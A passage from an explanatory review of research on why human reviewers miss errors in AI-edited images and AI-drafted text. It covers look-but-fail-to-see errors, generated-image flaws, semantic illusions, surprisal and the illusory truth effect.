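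Participants looked at the edit in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited picture (81%), but they called the picture modified in only 841 (49%). Of the 863 misses, at most 323 were edits they never looked at, so at least 540 (63%) were look-but-fail-to-see errors. This is close to the roughly 70% that Kundel, Nodine and Carmody found among missed lung nodules, although the tasks and eye-tracking equipment were very different.

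Small edits received 15.5% of the looking time on average and large ones 59.5%, while plausibility made no reliable difference. The gap is partly due to area, since a larger region would get more looking time even if people's eyes moved at random. Deng therefore also divided each edit's share of looking time by its share of the picture's area. By this measure, small edits drew more attention relative to their size than large ones did.

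The reported gap on that measure seems too large. If every small edit covered at least 5% of the picture, the average ratio for small edits is at most 3.1. If no large edit covered more than 40%, the average for large edits is at least 1.49. The gap should then be no more than about 1.6, but the estimate from Deng's model is 1.96. Some of the small edits may have covered less than the intended 5%.

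Plausibility had the stronger effect on judgment. Deng reports the effects as regression coefficients, but does not state which numbers represented the two conditions in the model, and the meaning of the coefficients depends on those numbers. The published p-values suggest that they were −0.5 and +0.5. In the accuracy model, the p-values imply that the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the size effect, as this coding would produce. Coding the conditions as 0 and 1 would make the ratio only about 1.4.

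On that reading, the coefficient of 0.774 means the odds of a correct judgment were about 2.2 times as high for implausible edits as for plausible ones, averaged over both sizes. With 49% of judgments correct overall, that works out to roughly 59% correct for implausible edits and 40% for plausible ones. Among edits that people had looked at, the odds of a look-but-fail-to-see error were about half as high when the edit was implausible (coefficient −0.611, odds ratio 0.54).

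Deng ran twelve statistical tests and corrected for their number, which lowered the threshold for significance to about 0.004. Three effects met it: size on attention relative to area, plausibility on accuracy, and plausibility on look-but-fail-to-see errors. Deng concludes that detection has two stages, in which size determines whether an edit captures attention and plausibility determines whether people recognise it. The roles of size and plausibility may overlap, since larger edits also had somewhat better odds of a correct judgment (p = 0.011), and missing a strict threshold does not show that an effect is absent.

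The analysis leaves out the unedited pictures, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and some of the misses could reflect caution about reporting an edit. The comparison between plausible and implausible edits is more reliable, because participants did not know which kind was coming and presumably applied the same threshold to both.

Another limit is that webcam eye tracking has an error of 1 to 1.4 degrees of visual angle, so the software will have misjudged whether participants looked at some small edits. The main model allowed for differences in skill between participants, but not for some photographs being harder than others. Deng reports that adding differences in difficulty barely changed the estimates for accuracy and look-but-fail-to-see errors. No version allowed the effect of plausibility to vary between photographs. AI systems also planned the edits and screened them for visible defects,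 and people might have disagreed with some of the systems' judgments of what was plausible.

An older study of hand-edited photographs supports the finding about plausibility. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) asked 707 people whether photographs had been digitally altered. Participants caught 60% of the altered photographs and wrongly suspected 28% of the originals, which gives a d′ of 0.80. In a second experiment with 659 people and new photographs, the figures were 65% and 42%. In the first experiment, participants caught physically implausible changes, such as a shadow on the wrong side of a face, more often than plausible ones, such as smoothed skin or an added boat.

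Nightingale and colleagues also asked people to point to the altered region. Many who correctly said a photograph had been altered chose the wrong part of it. Deng's participants did not have to locate the edit, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses or suspicions about an unaltered part of the picture. A reviewer who correctly suspects an error but corrects the wrong object leaves the false detail in place.

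An edit's size and plausibility only partly predict whether people will miss it. In Deng's data, a formula based on these two properties had a correlation of 0.48 with how often people looked at an edit and still missed it, which accounts for about 23% of the variation between pictures. A computer model that imitated human eye movements raised the correlation to 0.55.

When reviewing AI-edited pictures, people are more likely to miss a change that fits the scene than one that looks out of place. Suppose an estate agent asks an AI system to brighten a photograph of a kitchen, and the system also replaces the gas hob with an electric one. A reviewer may look straight at the hob and see a normal kitchen. As with the wrong losartan dose, only someone who has the original or remembers it well can spot the error.

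### Flaws in fully generated images

A picture that an AI system generates entirely from a written prompt has no original to compare it with, so reviewers often look for visible flaws instead. The largest study of which flaws people notice is *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 50,444 people visited a public website in 2024 and judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The main set contained 149 photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, which the researchers had selected for realism from more than 3,000. Apart from the pictures that over 90% of people judged correctly, visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35.

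The researchers then examined the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of people had recognised as AI-made, and sorted their flaws into five types. Visitors could also write down why they thought an image was AI-generated.

| Type of flaw | Examples | Images with this flaw | Comments that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Slack guitar strings, garbled lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomy | Extra or missing fingers | 51% | 61% |
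| Texture and style | Waxy skin, a film-like look | 39% | 30% |
| Physics | Shadows pointing in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Social setting | Swimwear at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

People commented most on bodies and much less on objects and lettering, although the researchers found functional faults in more of the images. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the comments were optional and not limited to these 218 images, and a language model sorted them into types. The comments may also reflect what people find easy to describe.

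Accuracy differed much less between types of fault than the comments did. People recognised images with anatomical faults 65.0% of the time, those with stylistic faults 64.9% and those with functional faults 64.1%. Many images had several kinds of fault, which blurs the comparison. But accuracy was between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, for 33% of images with functional faults, compared with 21% for anatomical faults and 22% for stylistic ones. People recognised a picture of three students with malformed fingers 84% of the time, but one with a lopsided, slackly strung tennis racket only 54% of the time.

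Kamali and colleagues point out that faults of function often lie outside the main subject of a picture and that spotting them takes some familiarity with the object. The first point matches the flicker experiment, where people were slower to find changes in marginal parts of a scene. Their study does not show how well people spot garbled lettering, because it counted lettering together with other faults of function. It also included too few images with faults of physics for a useful comparison.

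More viewing time helped. From the sixth picture on, the website randomly limited how long people could look.

| Viewing time | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% to 77% within the first five seconds and then levelled off. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18% for images with functional faults and by 11% for those with anatomical or stylistic faults. People may look at faces and hands first and only later reach a belt buckle or a sign in the background, which would explain the difference. For one image, accuracy rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty.

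In the first experiment by Nightingale and colleagues, by contrast, people who answered faster were more often right. But they chose their own pace and probably decided quickly when the answer was obvious, so the result does not show that hurrying helps. Kamali's team assigned the times at random, so their study is better evidence of what extra time does. A longer look can reveal only flaws that are visible in the picture, so it would not help the estate agent's reviewer discover that the kitchen used to have a gas hob.

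Like the studies of AI text described earlier, this one tests whether people can tell where something came from. A visitor who notices waxy skin can stop there and never see the impossible buckle, but a reviewer has to find every flaw that matters. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) comes a little closer to the reviewer's task. It showed people 52 generated images and had them mark one or two points that looked artificial and explain their choice, though marking a suspicious point is still easier than finding all the flaws.

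The flaws soon become outdated. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as a moving target, since image generators improve while people learn new cues. According to *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Högemann and colleagues found in 2025 that people recognised far fewer images from more advanced models. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) reports that 165 people averaged only 54% accuracy, taking about seven seconds per picture. Kamali's team found much higher accuracy at similar viewing times, but better generators may not be the main reason for the difference, because Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases.

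Hand-picking makes AI-generated images harder to recognise. When Kamali and colleagues generated 482 new images from prompts they had already used, 84% were easier to recognise than the hand-picked ones. People who make pictures with AI also tend to make several and keep the most convincing one. Before a reviewer sees a picture, someone may have discarded the versions with six fingers without checking whether the one they kept shows the right product.

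## Wrong words that fit: proofreading misses and semantic illusions

Reviewers sometimes have only the text and their own knowledge to help them spot a wrong word. The AI's letter to Maria Keller might say that "lisinopril, like other beta blockers, can cause a dry cough". Her doctor knows that lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor and could catch the mistake without opening any record. But the doctor may miss it, because ACE inhibitors and beta blockers are both common medicines for high blood pressure and the wrong term fits the topic. Psychologists call it a semantic illusion when readers know the right word but fail to notice a wrong one that fits.

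Readers also overlook errors of form, such as a word printed twice. Language models rarely make this kind of error, but it is easier to study than a wrong meaning because researchers can check whether the reader's eyes landed on it.

### Repeated, missing and swapped words

Readers who search a text for the letter "t" miss it more often in "the" than in "rather". Healy proposed in 1976 that this missing-letter effect occurs because people recognise a very common word as a single unit, which makes its letters harder to notice (described in Greenberg, Koriat and Vellutino, 1998).

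Familiarity with a whole text might hide errors in a similar way. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) studied the common intuition that people find it harder to proofread their own writing than someone else's. This matters for AI review because a reviewer who has asked for five rounds of changes knows the draft almost as well as an author would.

Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, measured how often people miss a repeated or omitted "the". Fifty-one students read sentences for comprehension while a camera tracked their eyes. After most sentences, they answered a question about the content. After each of the 36 test sentences, they instead had to say whether anything had been wrong with it, when it was no longer on the screen.

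| Error | Example | Noticed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated noun | jumped off the swing swing | 90% | 3.2 |
| Missing "the" | jumped off swing | 67.5% | 2.3 |
| Repeated "the" | jumped off the the swing | 46% | 1.8 |

Students reported an error in only 3.1% of the correct sentences, and the d′ values in all three rows use that rate. The students knew such questions would come up, so people who are simply reading probably miss more errors.

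Swapped words are easier to notice. In *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions* (Huang and Staub, 2021), readers missed about 14% of swaps such as "The boy on sat the school bus". *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* found that readers' attention to naturally occurring errors also varied with the type of error.

### Skipped, or seen and corrected

Some of these misses may happen because the eyes skip the error. Readers often skip short words, and in the correct sentences the students looked directly at "the" only about half the time. But Staub, Dodge and Cohen found that students who looked at both copies of a repeated "the" still noticed the repetition only 66% of the time. If every student had looked at both copies and noticed the repetition at that rate, the share of misses would have fallen from 54% to 34%. Skipping therefore explains little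 more than a third of the misses, and possibly less, since people who look at every word may also be reading more attentively.

Beginning readers provide further evidence against skipping as the explanation. Huang and Staub describe a study of 17 children aged seven and eight, who read slowly and rarely skipped the critical words. The children reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a repeated "the", about as often as they did in correct sentences.

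The other explanation is that readers take in the words but the sentence they expect wins. Gibson and colleagues developed this idea as the noisy-channel theory, which treats reading as an inference about what the writer meant:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

The first term on the right is how likely a writer is to have meant a given sentence. The second is how easily that sentence could have turned into what the reader perceived, through a slip by the writer or the reader. When both are high, the reader settles on the intended sentence and may never notice the error.

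A sentence with one "the" is far more likely than one with two in a row, so the first term favours the correction. According to Staub, Dodge and Cohen, the second term favours it too, because readers often recognise "the" before their eyes reach it, and then land on it anyway. They are used to taking in the same "the" twice, so a second one is weak evidence of a repetition. Readers take in the same noun twice less often, which would explain why they nearly always catch a repeated noun.

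The theory also predicts that readers will miss some errors of meaning. Huang and Staub cite an experiment in which people fairly often understood "The ball fell from the floor to the table" to mean that the ball fell from the table to the floor, presumably because speakers mix up prepositions. An AI draft might say that Keller will "switch from losartan to lisinopril" when the doctor planned the reverse. A doctor who remembers the plan may understand the intended switch, but a pharmacist who has never seen the plan would probably take the sentence literally.

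Readers can still notice an error when they understand what the writer meant. In a 2026 experiment, students objected to 70% of sentences such as "Tom tossed the ball his dog", although the missing "to" is easy to supply.

It is also unclear whether readers register an error before they correct it. If they did, we might expect their eyes to hesitate. But Huang and Staub found that when readers missed a repeated "the" or a swapped pair of words, their eye movements did not detectably differ from those of people reading correct sentences. Huang and Staub suggest that a reader sometimes holds two words in mind before fitting either into the sentence, and so settles on "sat on" before "on sat" causes any difficulty. Other researchers have proposed that people recognise several words at once and lose track of their order. Huang and Staub doubt this, partly because it would not explain why people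 miss a repeated "the" much more often than a repeated noun.

Wrong meanings may affect readers more, even when they go unnoticed. *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action* found that, in sentences with a wrong antonym, such as "high" where the context called for "low", readers went back more often to wrong words they had failed to detect. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* also reports some evidence that readers unconsciously process anomalies they miss, but describes the effects as weak.

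### Moses, Noah and where to bury the survivors

The best-known semantic illusion is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take in the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of experiments on such questions, starting with Erickson and Mattson's in 1981. In their first experiment, which used only four questions, people fell for the illusion 52% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. A reviewer's task is closer to judging statements, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

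Barton and Sanford (1993) tested an error that people can notice without knowing the Bible. They asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried, and varied how the question described the survivors.

| Whom the question proposed to bury | Noticed the problem |
|---|---|
| The survivors | 60% |
| The injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |
| The surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
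| The surviving dead | 23% |

"Survivors" are by definition alive, while "injured" only implies that people are alive. More than three quarters of people miss the contradiction in "the surviving dead," apparently because "dead" fits so well with burial.

The type of crash also affected how many people noticed the problem. Across four wordings of the question, 26% to 46% noticed it when the survivors had been in a plane crash, compared with 73% to 93% for a bicycle crash. People associate plane crashes with many deaths, so burial seems to fit. The impossible request was the same in both cases, so a reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on the surrounding story as well as the error itself.

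### How close the wrong word is

People are more likely to miss a wrong word when it is closer in meaning to the right one. One of Büttner's test sentences, about vulnerability to kryptonite, names Superman, Batman or Thatcher, depending on the version. A hurried reader might miss the error with Batman, who is also a comic-book hero, but would almost certainly notice Thatcher.

Several of the experiments in Büttner's table measured this effect. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) found that people accepted 29% of false statements when the wrong name was closely related to the right one and 16% when it was not. In an experiment by Shafto and MacKay (2000), people caught 91% of unrelated substitutes, 77% of ones that sounded like the right name and 67% of ones related in meaning. They caught only 51% of names that were close in both sound and meaning.

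Even a newly learned association can make people miss a wrong name. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had some people memorise the wrong name together with a concept from the sentence in which it would later appear. This raised the rate of illusions from 30% to 44% for closely related names, and from 17% to 32% for less related ones. People therefore missed a less related name they had memorised with the concept about as often as a closely related one they had not.

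"Beta blockers" is a close substitute for "ACE inhibitors" in the letter to Keller. "Antibiotics" is also a medical term, but "Lisinopril, like other antibiotics" would be a worse fit, and her doctor would be more likely to notice it.

### Why knowing the answer does not prevent the miss

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the evidence on why people miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. People seem to overlook the wrong name, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think was meant. They accept false statements even when their only task is to judge whether the statements are true. They also find it easier to ignore such errors on purpose than to report them, which would be odd if they were noticing the errors.

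People also don't seem to skip the wrong word. In an experiment by Reder and Kusbit (1991), people read questions one word at a time. They spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.

A third possibility is that people know the fact but fail to recall it in time. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had people study the relevant facts shortly before the questions. This made them faster and better at answering, but the illusion rate hardly changed, at 31% for facts they had studied and 35% for the others. A reviewer who reads up on a subject before checking a draft may therefore know more but still miss this kind of error.

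Kamas and colleagues favour partial matching as the explanation. When people read a question, they compare it with what they remember and accept it if the two overlap enough. They need some tolerance because other people rarely phrase a fact exactly as they remember it. Moses is similar enough to Noah to pass, since both are Old Testament figures to whom God gave instructions, but Nixon is not. Something similar happened in the "hat" and "cap" experiments, where readers had stored the first word too vaguely to notice a similar one in its place.

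Kamas and colleagues tested whether drawing attention to the critical word helps people notice distortions. Students studied facts such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark", with the critical word, the answer or nothing in capitals. They later fell for 24% of distorted questions if the critical word had been in capitals, 29% if nothing had, and 33% if the answer had. But students who had seen the critical word in capitals also objected more often to normal questions. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so the capitals probably changed only the criterion. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports a similar trade-off with a hard-to-read font, which helped people catch distorted questions but reduced their correct answers to normal ones.

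In another of their experiments, which is closer to review, students who only had to look for distortions caught 62% of them, compared with 40% for students who also had to answer the questions. Büttner's summary also attributes at least part of this gain to a lower criterion. The students with no other task still missed more than a third of the distortions, even though a later test showed that they knew the facts.

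One method did raise detection from 48% to 59% among people who also answered the questions. Before the distorted question, the researchers asked another that highlighted a difference between the right name and the wrong one, rather than a similarity. For Keller's doctor, that might mean thinking about how ACE inhibitors differ from beta blockers just before reading the letter, which is hard to arrange when nobody has found the error yet.

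### Do language models make errors that fit?

These experiments suggest an argument for why people might find AI errors particularly hard to notice. It relies on surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

Suppose an AI system is filling in the dose in "start losartan __ mg once daily". It assigns "50" a probability of 0.25 and "5" a probability of 0.001, and both are wrong.

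−log₂(0.25) = 2 bits

−log₂(0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Each additional bit means that the word is half as probable, so the difference of about 8 bits makes "50" 250 times as probable as "5". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Readers tend to miss wrong words that have low surprisal for them.
2. Language models tend to choose words that are probable in context.
3. Words that are probable for the model are also probable for the reader.

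If all three premises are true, readers will tend to miss a language model's wrong words. Each premise is partly right but needs qualification.

**Low surprisal and misses.** The evidence on closeness of meaning indirectly supports the first premise. Two findings described earlier also support it indirectly. Most physicians passed over a routine eye examination in a radiology report, and people often failed to recognise plausible edits in photographs. But none of these studies measured surprisal.

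Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, did use such a measure. Students read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", where the verb should be "is", and then said whether anything had been wrong. GPT-2, an early language model, gives "are" a probability of 0.003 in this sentence (8.4 bits of surprisal) and 0.046 when the sentence begins with "The editors" (4.4 bits).

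Students usually missed the wrong verb, despite its high surprisal. They objected to 21.7% of the sentences with this kind of error and to 8.5% of the correct ones, so they were both poor at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.6) and reluctant to object (criterion of about 1.1). Most of them probably knew the rule. When the researchers showed 28 students one of the sentences and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 said no and explained why. In a second experiment, the researchers added sentences with more obvious errors, such as "The driveway were slick". Students caught 82% of those, and they also caught more of the subtle errors (35.5%).

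Surprisal did slow reading slightly when students missed the error, though they were not aware of anything wrong. They spent about 20 milliseconds longer on the verb and the word after it than they did in correct sentences, and the difference in surprisal fully explained this delay.

Readers often miss a repeated "the", which is another improbable word. They nearly always catch a repeated noun, which is also improbable, so surprisal alone cannot explain the difference. The noisy-channel theory explains it better because it also accounts for how easily the error could have arisen. In the sentence about the editor, "are" agrees with the nearby word "magazines", much as Moses fits with the ark.

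**How models choose words.** The second premise is that language models build a text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and usually choosing one of the more probable ones. But many options that are each improbable can together be fairly likely. If 200 unusual doses each had a probability of 0.001, a model that chose in proportion to probability would pick one of them a fifth of the time.

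A word can also have high surprisal without looking wrong. If an AI draft invents the date of a follow-up appointment, and every day of the year is equally likely, the invented date and the correct one both have a surprisal of about 8.5 bits, so surprisal gives the reader no clue to the error. The first premise should therefore be that readers are likely to miss a wrong detail when it is no more surprising than the right one would have been. This covers names, dates and figures, which the original premise leaves out.

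The third premise is the weakest, because the model and the reviewer may have different information. A model that drafts a note from a doctor's record has the record in its context, while a reviewer who hasn't opened the record has only the draft and general knowledge to go by. The wrong losartan dose, for example, is surprising only to someone who has just read the right one. Staub, Wolf and Dillon's result suggests that even a simple model's probabilities can approximate readers' expectations, but only for the grammar of everyday sentences read by students.

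Experts have different expectations from other readers, so a cardiologist would find "lisinopril, like other beta blockers" much more surprising than most patients would. An expert may also retrieve the right term faster. According to Büttner's summary of Hannon and Daneman (2001), how readily people could access their knowledge helped predict how well they coped with closely related substitutes. But studying the facts beforehand hardly reduced illusions in Reder and Kusbit's experiments, and none of the experiments in Büttner's table compared experts with novices. Expertise probably helps most with errors that only an expert could recognise. It is less clear whether it also helps people notice wrong words that they already know enough to catch.

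### Minor and major hallucinations in 2024

An early experiment on AI text fits the argument but does not test it directly. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 answer general questions in three ways. For a question about the sun's colour seen from space, the genuine answer was white. A "minor hallucination" gave it a pale violet hue, and a "major hallucination" claimed that space agencies were hiding its neon green colour.

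In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Half saw a warning beside each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48% | 57% |

Nahar and colleagues understate how well participants did without a warning when they describe detection as at or below chance. Someone who picks at random from a five-point scale would call fewer than half the answers inaccurate, because the scale includes a middle option. People could partly tell the answers apart, giving average ratings of 3.99 to genuine answers, 3.21 to minor hallucinations and 2.43 to major ones. Many apparently had some doubts about the minor hallucinations but not enough to call them inaccurate.

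The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of hallucination but not of genuine answers (3.98 without it and 4.00 with it). Unlike the capitals in the Moses experiments, it seems to have helped people tell true from false rather than just making them more suspicious. But the improvement was small, and people who saw the warning still missed about two thirds of the minor hallucinations. They were also no less likely to click "like" or "share" on false answers.

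The comparison between minor and major hallucinations is weaker evidence about plausibility than it seems. The researchers defined minor ones as too subtle to be identified immediately, so people would be expected to find them harder to identify, as they did. The major ones also differed in tone, with talk of secrets and revelations, so even someone who knew nothing about the sun could have noticed them.

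The researchers also got the model to invent false answers on purpose, by presenting the task as a game. After such a request, a neon green sun may well be a probable output. A model's probabilities depend on the request, which is another reason not to assume that they match the reader's. A model asked to answer correctly would be unlikely to make this mistake. The experiment is also nearly three years old, and the subtle errors of current models may be harder to notice than those of GPT-3.5.

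More recent work has not yet settled the matter. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Detects Better*, gave 346 questions with errors to 251 people and five language models, and found that the models were generally more accurate. They grouped the errors by type, such as logical or common-sense, rather than by how well they fitted the context. A test of the surprisal argument would need natural errors from AI drafts, with estimates of how surprising readers find the wrong detail and the right one. It would also need true but surprising details, like those in the test Peh and colleagues describe, to measure false alarms.

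## Noticed but believed: fluency and the feeling of truth

Suppose the AI's letter to Maria Keller also says that the cough should clear up within two days of stopping lisinopril. It usually takes one to four weeks, and sometimes longer. Her doctor reads the sentence, briefly wonders whether it is right, decides that it sounds right and approves the letter. The doctor noticed the claim, understood it and believed it, whereas a reader who falls for a semantic illusion never notices the wrong word.

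Judgments of truth depend partly on processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read or perceive. People are somewhat more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in, even when the ease has nothing to do with whether the statement is true. AI text is usually easy to read, so fluency is a popular explanation for why people believe its errors. The general effect is well established, but the recent experiments on AI text mostly varied factors other than fluency.

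### Why ease can pass for truth

Ease of processing is often a reasonable clue to truth. True statements tend to fit with what people already know, and people often come across them more than once, so they are easier to process on average. Polished writing was also a clue to the author's competence. As Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, it used to take education and editing, but people can now get it from a language model with almost no effort.

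How far a reader should trust the clue depends on how much more often true statements are easy to read than false ones:

P(true | easy) / P(false | easy) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)]

Suppose half of the statements a reader meets are true, and 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones are easy to read. An easy statement is then twice as likely to be true as false, a probability of 67%. If a language model writes its true and false statements equally smoothly, an easy statement has only a 50% chance of being true. A reader who still treats ease of reading as a sign of truth will believe too many false statements.

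### Repeated statements

Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process without giving any reason to believe it. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The students did this three times, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known the answers. One false example, cited in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." Some statements were repeated in every session, and students became more inclined to believe them, whether or not they were true. Ratings of the other statements did not change.

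Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways of measuring it. Researchers can compare how people rate the same statement the first and second time they encounter it, or compare their ratings of repeated and new statements. Across 51 studies, the effect was 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and about 0.5 by the second.

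Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) updated this work in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They cite a review in which 96% of studies reported significant results, which suggests that some studies without significant results were never published. After correcting for this kind of bias, they estimated a modest effect of 0.37. If one person rated repeated statements and another rated new ones, the first person's average rating would be higher about 60% of the time.

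The effect also depends on what people are doing when they first read a statement.

| Task at first reading | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Just reading or listening | 0.47 |
| Something unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting it is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether it is true | 0.10 |

These figures come from different studies, but the effect was still smaller in the last group after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies. This is encouraging for reviewers who check facts from the start. But if a reviewer asks for five rounds of changes and spends the first four on tone and length, a false sentence may already be familiar by the time they check the facts.

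The protection from judging truth early seems to fade after about two days, according to Ye and colleagues. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes further studies in which judging early did not help people who lacked the relevant knowledge, for example with the false statement that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. A small effect of repetition also doesn't mean that people make few mistakes, because they can believe a false statement the first time, as Keller's doctor did with the sentence about the cough.

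Repetition can make a claim more believable even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 for exact repetitions and 0.63 for paraphrases, though only 16 results concerned paraphrases and the difference could be due to chance. An AI report that repeats a false figure in its summary, body and conclusion may therefore make the figure more believable each time. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. When people learned during the first reading that a particular statement was false, they later rated it slightly less true than new statements, on average, but reviewers can only be told this if someone has already found the error.

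Fluency may not be the whole explanation. The rival referential theory holds that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, and that people judge a statement true when those links are numerous and consistent. The two accounts make many of the same predictions about repetition, so the effects of repetition alone can't establish that the feeling of ease is responsible. In *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, Mikell and Powell (2022) question whether a higher truth rating amounts to real belief. This distinction may matter less for a reviewer, because approving a false sentence does the same harm whether the reviewer firmly believes it or only leans towards believing it.

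### Print and photographs

Researchers can make a statement easier to process without repeating it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the easy ones significantly more often.

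*Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (Newman et al., 2012) reports that people were more likely to accept claims such as "Giraffes are the only mammals that cannot jump" when a photograph appeared beside them, although the photograph gave no evidence either way. In another experiment, some people judged the claim that a celebrity was alive and others the claim that the celebrity was dead. For little-known celebrities, the same photograph made both claims seem truer, so people weren't treating it as evidence that the celebrity was alive. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect. A picture may simply make a claim easier to think about.

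People can also learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) taught people to do this by giving them practice with feedback in which the easy statements tended to be false. In principle, reviewers could learn to distrust smooth writing in the same way. But if an AI system's true and false sentences are equally smooth, such training would make reviewers suspicious of both, and they would raise more false alarms without getting better at telling the two apart.

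Making text harder to read does not solve the problem either. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave 40 students trick questions in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and those who read them in a faint, hard-to-read type did much better. The proposed explanation was that difficulty makes people think more carefully. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that the hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but did not help them reason better. This result does not contradict the effect of print on judgments of truth, because people can find a statement less convincing without thinking any harder about it.

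### When the reader knows better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer even to people who showed in a later test that they knew the right answer. The statements included well-known falsehoods such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". The finding contradicted psychologists' long-held assumption that people rely on how easy a statement is to process only when they do not know the answer.

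This could happen in two ways. People might consult their knowledge first and turn to ease only when nothing comes to mind, or they might go by ease first and consult their knowledge only when the statement doesn't feel easy. Fazio and colleagues put both possibilities into mathematical models. K is the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability of relying on ease, and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

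Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how often people would then accept a false statement.

| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge (K = 0), either model | 55% | 65% |
| Good knowledge (K = 0.8), knowledge first | 11% | 13% |
| Good knowledge (K = 0.8), ease first | 19% | 37% |

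The models make the same prediction for people who know nothing relevant but sharply different ones for people who do. If people consult their knowledge first, smooth or repeated text should rarely mislead an expert reviewer. If they first go by how easy a statement is to process, the expert will sometimes accept a false one without consulting what they know. Heck and Schmidt relate the choice between the models to whether repetition makes people worse at telling true from false or only more inclined to say "true".

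Fazio and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. In the knowledge-first formula, F and G appear only in a single combination, so no set of answers can separate them. The 2015 version also assumed that people retrieve their knowledge equally well for true and false statements. But a false statement matches a person's memory less closely than a true one, and the person must also notice the conflict. With both problems fixed, the two models fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well.

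Two new experiments then favoured the knowledge-first model. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition raised belief in all three, by 0.37 standard deviations for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model fitted them poorly.

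In the second, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. One helpful hint, shown before the false claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Students were much better at telling true from false after helpful hints than after irrelevant ones, but helpful hints did not detectably reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted the data better, though neither model fitted them well.

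On either account, knowledge protects people only when they retrieve it. Keller's doctor may have learned years ago that this kind of cough takes weeks to clear. If the doctor doesn't recall that fact while reading the letter, he or she is in the same position as someone who never learned it. The evidence now leans towards the view that people who do recall the relevant fact usually rely on it over how true a claim feels.

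### Is fluency why people believe AI errors?

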